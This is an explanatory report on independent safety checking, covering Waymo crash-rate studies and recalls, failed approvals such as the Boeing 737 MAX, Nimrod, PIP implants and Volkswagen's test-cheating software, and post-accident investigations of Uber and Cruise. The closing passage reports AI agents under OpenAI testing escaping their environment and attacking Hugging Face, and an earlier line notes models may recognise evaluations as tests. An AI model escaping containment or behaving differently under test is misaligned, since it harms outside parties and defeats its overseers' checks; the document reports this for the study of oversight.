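Insurance claims are another source. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. People can claim for crashes that the police never hear about, so these figures are a useful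 check on police data. But they cover liability claims, which mostly arise when somebody blames the insured car, and other cars cause most of Waymo's crashes. The analysis is also not fully independent, because Waymo published it and, according to Quartz, collaborated on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the strongest outside study of Waymo's driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, paid for it. None of the three authors is from Waymo, though two had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the human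 rate of 4.06.

The table shows Waymo's rate for several kinds of crash as a share of the human rate. A value of 1 would mean the two rates are equal.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Waymo hits the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
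| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| No other vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

The results for cars are strong, but those for pedestrians and cyclists are too uncertain to show a difference. Waymo's own figures, which cover more miles, are much more favourable. An earlier edition of its online data reported 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. No outside study of similar size has yet checked these figures.

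Results also differ between cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure comes from only two crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. Relatively few of the self-driving cars' crashes happened while turning across oncoming traffic or involved no other vehicle. In the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, whereas for human-driven vehicles the two were equally common. These findings agree with the IIHS results, but they cannot show that any other company's cars crash less often than human drivers, because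 cars that had every type of crash twice as often as human drivers would have the same mix.

### How analysts build the human benchmark

Teoh and colleagues took human drivers' crashes from police records in California, Arizona and Texas, and their mileage from federal estimates for the same urban areas. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and its mileage from Waymo.

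So even the outside study relies on the company's own mileage figures. A modest error in them would not change the conclusion, because Waymo would have crashed at the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Waymo did more than half of this driving in Phoenix, where the human crash rate is relatively high, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove only changes the 68 per cent to 67.

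Road type matters more. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes and mileage from the human data, but they could not match the remaining roads exactly. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may have driven mostly on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder, but nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to show how much this affects the result. Waymo also uses a human benchmark for surface streets, which cannot show how safe its cars are on freeways.

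Under-reporting by human drivers distorts the comparison in the other direction. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, and one report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Even when a crash injures someone, American drivers don't report it to the police about a third of the time.

Analysts correct for unreported crashes by human drivers in three main ways. Waymo's researchers have added an estimate of these crashes to the human total, which makes the result depend on that estimate. They have also compared only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag, but this leaves fewer crashes to count. Teoh and colleagues read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They included all the doubtful cases. Without these, Waymo's 64 crashes would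 fall to 25 and its advantage would look larger.

But the companies write those descriptions and may leave things out. Jang had an AI model judge the same kind of reports from their text alone. It dismissed 18 per cent of the crashes in which an airbag had gone off, because the description did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by checking a separate entry for airbags, but other omissions could still have led them to undercount Waymo's crashes.

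Injury figures are also harder to compare because robotaxis often drive with nobody inside. The car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 14 per cent of crashes involving empty driverless cars, 44 per cent of those involving occupied ones and 66 per cent of those involving human-driven vehicles. By this estimate, empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, unless the empty trips add a lot of traffic, but it does not show that the car drives better.

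Fatal crashes are too rare to show much about whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 over about 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about one in 50 million miles. Cars with that same rate would have about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. That distance is also far below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for such a comparison.

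The benchmark is average human driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a car safe. A lower rate also doesn't show whether Waymo would meet Britain's stricter standard of a careful and competent driver.

### Recalls and federal investigations in 2026

Several of Waymo's known faults hardly appear in its crash rate. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars recalled in December 2025 could stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its filing. A car can do this many times without affecting the crash statistics, as long as no child steps out in front of it.

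NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November 2025, but the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents with school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the software correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the correction. The problem therefore continued, but the correction may still have helped, because the fleet has been growing and schools probably reported incidents more readily once the problem was well known. To measure its effect, NHTSA would need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus before and after the correction.

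Another federal investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle. NHTSA recorded that a crossing guard and other children were nearby and that, according to Waymo, the child had minor injuries. Such a case can raise the question of whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, which a comparison with the average driver does not address.

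According to NHTSA, Waymo also recalled cars in the spring of 2026 because they could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. In the summer it recalled 3,871 cars that might enter freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars sometimes failing to recognise the zone and sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that Waymo's Field Safety Committee had begun reviewing six such events in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a correction.

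Waymo later resumed freeway rides, and the problem returned. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a closed construction area near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

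Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still developing a fix for the freeway fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

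Most of the low crash rates come from ordinary city streets, so these events do not contradict them. But a good record in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another, as California found when it allowed freeway driving and then had to withdraw permission. Human drivers also pass school buses and ignore police signals, and these events do not provide a rate to compare with theirs.

### Whether outside checks made Waymo safer

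Waymo's good record does not show that independent validation works. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audits cannot have produced the results that Teoh and colleagues reported for 2021 to 2024. Waymo did face other outside scrutiny in those years, including California's permits. But the state also let Cruise carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise withdrew its driverless cars in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian.

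A company that is careful about safety may also be more willing to invite auditors and publish its mileage. If so, audited companies would have better safety records even if the audits had no effect. For example, Waymo's sensors, its years of testing and its choice of streets could each explain its low crash rate without any effect from outside scrutiny.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need mileage data from similar companies that receive different amounts of outside scrutiny. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its miles by month, place and type of operation. That would make comparisons possible, although with so few companies, one unusual company could determine the result.

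A regulator could learn more from an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The regulator could randomly select some software releases for outside review before they go on the road, then count violations, such as passing a stopped school bus, under each release. Such violations are probably much more common than serious crashes, so a difference might show within months. The reviewers would need the power to delay a release or require changes, since otherwise the experiment would test only whether the company listens to them.

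## Case reports of approvals that failed

Two aircraft, a breast implant and a range of diesel cars passed official checks they should have failed. Only the Boeing 737 MAX had software that could take control from its operators, but a driverless car or an AI model could be wrongly approved in the same ways. Investigators could read internal emails and question staff, so their reports, unlike the approval rules, show what checkers did day to day.

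### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the plane was already at a high angle of attack, meaning that the nose pointed steeply into the oncoming air. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. When a sensor near the nose showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS did this without any command from the pilots, and their manual did not describe the system.

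Each Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, the software that could automatically push the nose down, used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, false readings triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

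The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the 737 MAX design in March 2017. American law lets the agency delegate much of the certification work to the manufacturer's staff, who then act on the agency's behalf. This helps because they know the aircraft well and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. However, Boeing paid the salaries of the representatives who checked its aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, records that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that month, 39 per cent of the representatives reported "undue pressure".

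Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline flights rarely make. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before approval, Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A slow aircraft near a stall does not produce a high G-force, so the new version relied on the angle of attack alone. One faulty sensor could now set off a much stronger movement, and MCAS could repeat it after the pilots corrected it.

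The change to MCAS called for a new safety assessment of the whole function. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to reflect the change. Boeing did not submit an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

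The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses covering MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. Boeing staff, who had less reason than the FAA to question the design, therefore gave final approval to the analyses most likely to expose its weakness.

Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about the wider role of MCAS, and that agency staff observed it during test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly supports this, finding that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups, and few people could have worked out from their own fragment what MCAS might do. Validators can therefore miss a danger even when much of the information they receive is accurate.

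Boeing also withheld information about MCAS. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing cited this result repeatedly in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule required it to. In 2013 a group of employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might require more certification work and pilot training. One of the representatives acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

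On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS. That same morning, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. Investigators could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

Boeing's engineers had noticed the weakness in MCAS. One of them, who was also one of the representatives, asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect the system, and in June 2016 raised a concern about repeated activations after a test flight. Boeing's experts decided that pilots could manage with familiar techniques, but nobody tested this assumption on ordinary crews facing several alarms at once. Boeing had also built a safer MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser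 only once per activation and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the controls.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's own draft review after that crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules, so in this respect the approval failed as validation even though it succeeded as verification.

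Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too high. According to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests the FAA ran during the review to measure how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

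### Delegation at Boeing since the crashes

Congress tightened the approval process in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that can act without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a new critical feature, it must review the assumptions about pilots that the design relies on. The law also forbids managers to interfere with employees who act for the FAA, but those employees still work for the manufacturer.

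Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* explains that the FAA approves a design once, through a type certificate, but every aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. MCAS was approved as part of the design. News reports that Boeing can again "self-certify" its jets refer to the final check on each aircraft as it leaves the factory.

The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began sharing the task with Boeing, with company and government inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the two sides reached similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA returned the power to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, citing eight months of data (FAA,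 2026).

The alternating weeks resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat but were a weaker test, because Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing results and that their authority depended on the outcome. Boeing and the agency also examined different aircraft. It would have been a better test if government inspectors had re-examined a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had just passed.

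Having the FAA do the final check instead of Boeing had not guaranteed a better one. The FAA had been certifying each new MAX itself for more than four years when a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. Bolts were missing behind the cabin wall, where a final inspection was unlikely to reveal the problem. This gives some support to the FAA's argument that its inspectors do more good earlier in production, where it plans to use the time it saves on final checks.

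Design approval has become more demanding in at least one case. When the FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, it said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the safety assessments and how pilots interact with the aircraft. But the Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is that the FAA should update the rule on changed products, which governs how much of an old design a manufacturer must reassess when it adds new technology. Boeing had certified the MAX under that rule as a version of a 1967 aircraft.

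In June 2026 the FAA also proposed matching some of its requirements to Europe's to cut the cost and time of certifying new airliners (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). Matching the requirements would not necessarily weaken them, but it won't give the agency more engineers to examine a late change.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, concluded that fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct beside a fuel tank. Engineers had installed the duct decades earlier, and a later modification for in-flight refuelling made fuel more likely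 to escape near it.

A safety case is meant to find a hazard like this. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned one for the Nimrod, and work on it ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, identified and assessed the hazards. A ministry project team had to decide what to do about those that remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The ministry paid both companies.

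BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The risk of fire from the hot duct was among them. Haddon-Cave found that at meetings in 2004 BAE nevertheless gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports or asking how many hazards were still open.

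The project team then treated the remaining risk as tolerable. The safety case rated a fuel leak as improbable, meaning that it might happen once or twice in the life of the whole fleet. The air force's board of inquiry checked the fault records and found an average of about 40 leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. An adviser could have found this error by requesting the maintenance data and doing some simple arithmetic.

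Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as a document to finish. He also criticised safety cases in general, saying that many were too long and obscure to use. Consultants wrote them with little help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. He wanted short "risk cases" that start from what could go wrong instead of from the conclusion that the aircraft is safe.

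The air force had already stopped both using the duct in flight and refuelling Nimrods in the air. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate safety separately from the people who buy and operate aircraft. The air force retired the last aircraft of this type that year.

The Nimrod case is evidence against treating who pays the adviser as the main problem. QinetiQ did not depend on BAE for its fee and had every formal reason to challenge BAE's work. But the ministry, which was the customer of both companies, also wanted the work signed off. Gujarat's factories wanted the same from their auditors, although they wanted to hide pollution and the ministry probably just wanted to complete a task. Changing who paid the adviser would not have helped unless the new client wanted to hear about problems.

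### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For about a decade, it filled many of the implants with a cheap industrial silicone that no authority had approved for medical use. To sell its implants in the EU, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body. It chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from the TÜV SÜD that audited Waymo.

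TÜV Rheinland assessed the design documents and PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials and for making and checking implants. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They did not look at PIP's business records or have any implants examined. PIP's documentation listed the approved silicone, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told the police that he had his staff hide the evidence that the company used another kind before the auditors came.

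French surgeons noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often and reported this to the national regulator. Its inspectors went to the factory in March 2010 and found containers of the unapproved material, exposing a fraud that had lasted through years of audits. The regulator took the implants off the market that month, and a French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown the auditors that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the rules of the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil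 their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to each country's law to decide when they must pay compensation.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to suspect PIP. French courts disagreed for years, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The judges disagreed about what the law required, but the audits still seem a poor way to detect fraud, because an auditor who must look harder only after finding something suspicious is unlikely to find it in documents that the fraudster wrote.

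The EU's later rules correct part of this problem by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples of the product. With one such visit every five years, PIP would probably have faced two during its fraud. The auditors would have had a reasonable chance of exposing the fraud by analysing the silicone, but little chance by rereading the procedures.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

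Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to emit far less pollution during official tests than in normal driving. In the United States, the company supported its applications with its own laboratory tests, and the Environmental Protection Agency rechecked some models. In Europe, national authorities approved the cars based on a standard laboratory test. Both the American and European tests measured emissions while the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds.

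The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean on the road. It expected to find good examples in the United States, where emissions limits were stricter, and had no particular suspicion of Volkswagen. It paid a team at West Virginia University a modest sum, usually reported as tens of thousands of dollars, to measure the emissions of three cars.

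The team connected a portable analyser in each car to the exhaust pipe and drove on motorways, in cities and up hills. They recorded the concentration of nitrogen oxides, the exhaust flow and the distance covered, then calculated the nitrogen oxides emitted per kilometre. They drove one of the cars from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes.

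Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a laboratory run by California's air regulator, and the BMW, also a diesel, did well on the same kinds of road. This ruled out faulty cars or equipment and left only explanations that involved some difference between the test and the road. The team did not accuse anyone of fraud when it published its results in 2014, and could not have proved fraud from three cars.

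After outside researchers measured high emissions from Volkswagen's cars, regulators spent more than a year trying to find out why. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, but California's engineers tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The agencies then refused to approve the next year's models, which forced Volkswagen to admit in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

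Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as the one in the laboratory. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls, and fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

### How the checks failed

The four cases illustrate different types of failure, though most involve more than one. The last column of the table is a judgement made with hindsight.

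| Case | Main type of failure | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Wrong object of checking: assessors relied on documents that described an earlier version | A new assessment of the final version, including a test with one faulty sensor |
| Nimrod | Procedure in place of judgement: people signed a safety case that the adviser had not read | A count of the open hazards and a look at the leak records |
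| PIP | Dependence on the maker: auditors saw what the company had prepared for them | A comparison of silicone purchases with output, or a laboratory test of implants on sale |
| Volkswagen | Test unlike real use: the cars recognised a predictable test | Measurements on the road |

Dependence on the maker also contributed to the failure at Boeing, which controlled the information and paid many of the checkers. It mattered less in the Volkswagen case, because California's own laboratory had passed the cars. The university team succeeded because it was independent and measured something different.

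Checking the wrong thing is the type of failure most likely to recur with autonomous systems, because their software changes so often. A robotaxi company could send its auditors accurate documents about a software version that its cars no longer run. PIP's auditors similarly approved a written procedure that the factory did not follow. Any audit of procedures, including TÜV SÜD's 2025 audits of Waymo, has this weakness.

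It is harder for new rules to prevent people from following procedure instead of using judgement. A regulator can require an adviser to read the reports, but the adviser can still read them without thinking. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and people with the authority to object. Another possibility is to put a few deliberate errors into a safety case before the adviser sees it and count how many the adviser reports, a test QinetiQ would have failed. Researchers plant faults in AI models in a similar way.

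When outsiders can buy or observe a product, they can check it in real use instead of relying on unrealistic tests. Anyone with the right equipment can drive behind a car or measure its exhaust without asking the maker. Outsiders can also buy access to an AI model, but the model may detect that their questions are a test, and privacy prevents them from reading other customers' conversations. The closest equivalent to the Volkswagen measurements would probably be for an auditor to examine a sample of real conversations under strict confidentiality.

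### How much four failures can show

Investigators write case reports about disasters. Nobody commissions a public report when a regulator's question leads a manufacturer to fit a second sensor before the first flight, so case reports leave out most of what independent checks achieve. They probably leave out many failures too, since a bad approval may never lead to a crash or a complaint.

Studying only failed approvals makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose a regulator delegates work to manufacturers in 100 approvals, and two of the aircraft later crash because of their design. Investigators will find delegation in both failures, but the 98 successes had it too. In practice, the FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and most other aviation authorities also delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise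 safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. It blamed the FAA's shortage of experienced staff and limited involvement with MCAS.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The engineer's question about a single sensor stands out now because faulty readings from one sensor led to two crashes, but engineers on an aircraft programme ask a huge number of such questions, and most have reassuring answers. A fair test of Boeing's process would compare how it handled this question with how it handled others that looked equally serious at the time.

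The purpose of each account also matters. Democratic staff wrote the House report, although the international specialists and the department's watchdog agreed with its main points about MCAS. The courts in the PIP case were deciding whether TÜV Rheinland owed patients money, so they did not need to determine which kind of audit would have best protected patients.

The MAX shows that certification can fail badly when a company adds a powerful automatic function late and describes it as a small change, but it is weak evidence that approval by outside authorities usually fails. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a worldwide average over five years of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger death on U.S. airlines in more than ten years. Its chair, Christopher Hart, a former head of the U.S. accident investigation agency, credited the FAA's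 certification process with a major role in this safety record. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators also contributed, and their share cannot be separated from certification's using these figures. Still, so few crashes would be very unlikely if the process routinely approved dangerous designs.

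## Case reports of investigations after an accident

How far back an accident investigator can trace a failure depends on who controls the records. Investigations of autonomous systems have ranged from a federal inquiry with legal powers to a six-day investigation by three researchers the company had invited.

### The air-accident model

The taxpayer-funded National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents on roads, railways and water. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, so it can criticise the department's regulators, including the FAA.

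The board's investigators have the legal power to enter property, examine wreckage, copy records and issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over material. A manufacturer cannot withhold data just because it is embarrassing or commercially valuable.

With about 400 staff, the board cannot employ experts on every machine, so it invites manufacturers, operators and unions to assist as "parties". A manufacturer's engineers might help to read a damaged recorder, for example. Parties may propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the conclusions. Parties may not publish evidence on their own or send lawyers or insurers to represent them. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash for publishing evidence, though Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) warned that parties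 facing large lawsuits have a conflict of interest, and recommended that the board use more outside experts.

The board publishes its factual evidence in a public docket and adopts major reports at open meetings. The law forbids it to release cockpit recordings, and this ban has become harder to reconcile with publishing the evidence. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that people used AI tools to reconstruct approximate audio from images of the sound in the docket for a UPS crash. One person did this in about ten minutes. The board temporarily took all its crash dockets offline.

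Finally, the board investigates without assigning blame. It names a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, and litigants cannot use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This gives witnesses less reason to keep quiet. The drawback is that the board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel while the automated system drove. The next day, the city's police chief said the crash would have been hard for either a human or an automated driver to avoid, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

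Uber supplied the car's recorded data, which did not match the earlier account. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier stopping-distance example, the car would have needed less than 40 metres to stop.

Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path properly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. When the system detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to react, but she was looking at her phone.

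Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements for the investigators. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

In its final report in November 2019, the board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The crash was mainly a failure of validation, since much of the software was working as designed.

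In practice, the investigation was not fully separate from blame, because naming a distracted operator as the probable cause sounds a lot like blaming her. In the separate criminal case, a prosecutor decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

The investigation clearly improved public understanding of the crash, but its effect on safety is less certain. Uber had removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in its test cars before the final report appeared. The board recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments, which the agency would then evaluate, but seven years later federal law still has no such requirement.

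### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the day after the accident and planned to show them the car's video rather than describe what happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the dragging later from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video.

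Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had happened in these meetings. The firm examined more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. In its January 2024 report, it concluded that Cruise had tried to show the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators.

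Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the car's system had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape because it clears the road. As in Tempe, a reasonable rule became dangerous in a situation the designers had not prepared for.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the state's utilities commission suspended the company's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. It recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports, and admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report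 to influence an investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's milder conclusion, though the two did not address exactly the same question. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

The law firm's report was far more critical of Cruise than one might expect, given that Cruise paid for the investigation. Cruise had already lost its permits and needed to regain the regulators' confidence, so a flattering report would have been of little use to it. A company that has not been caught does not have this incentive to accept a critical report.

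### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until about a week after the main attack. It then invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

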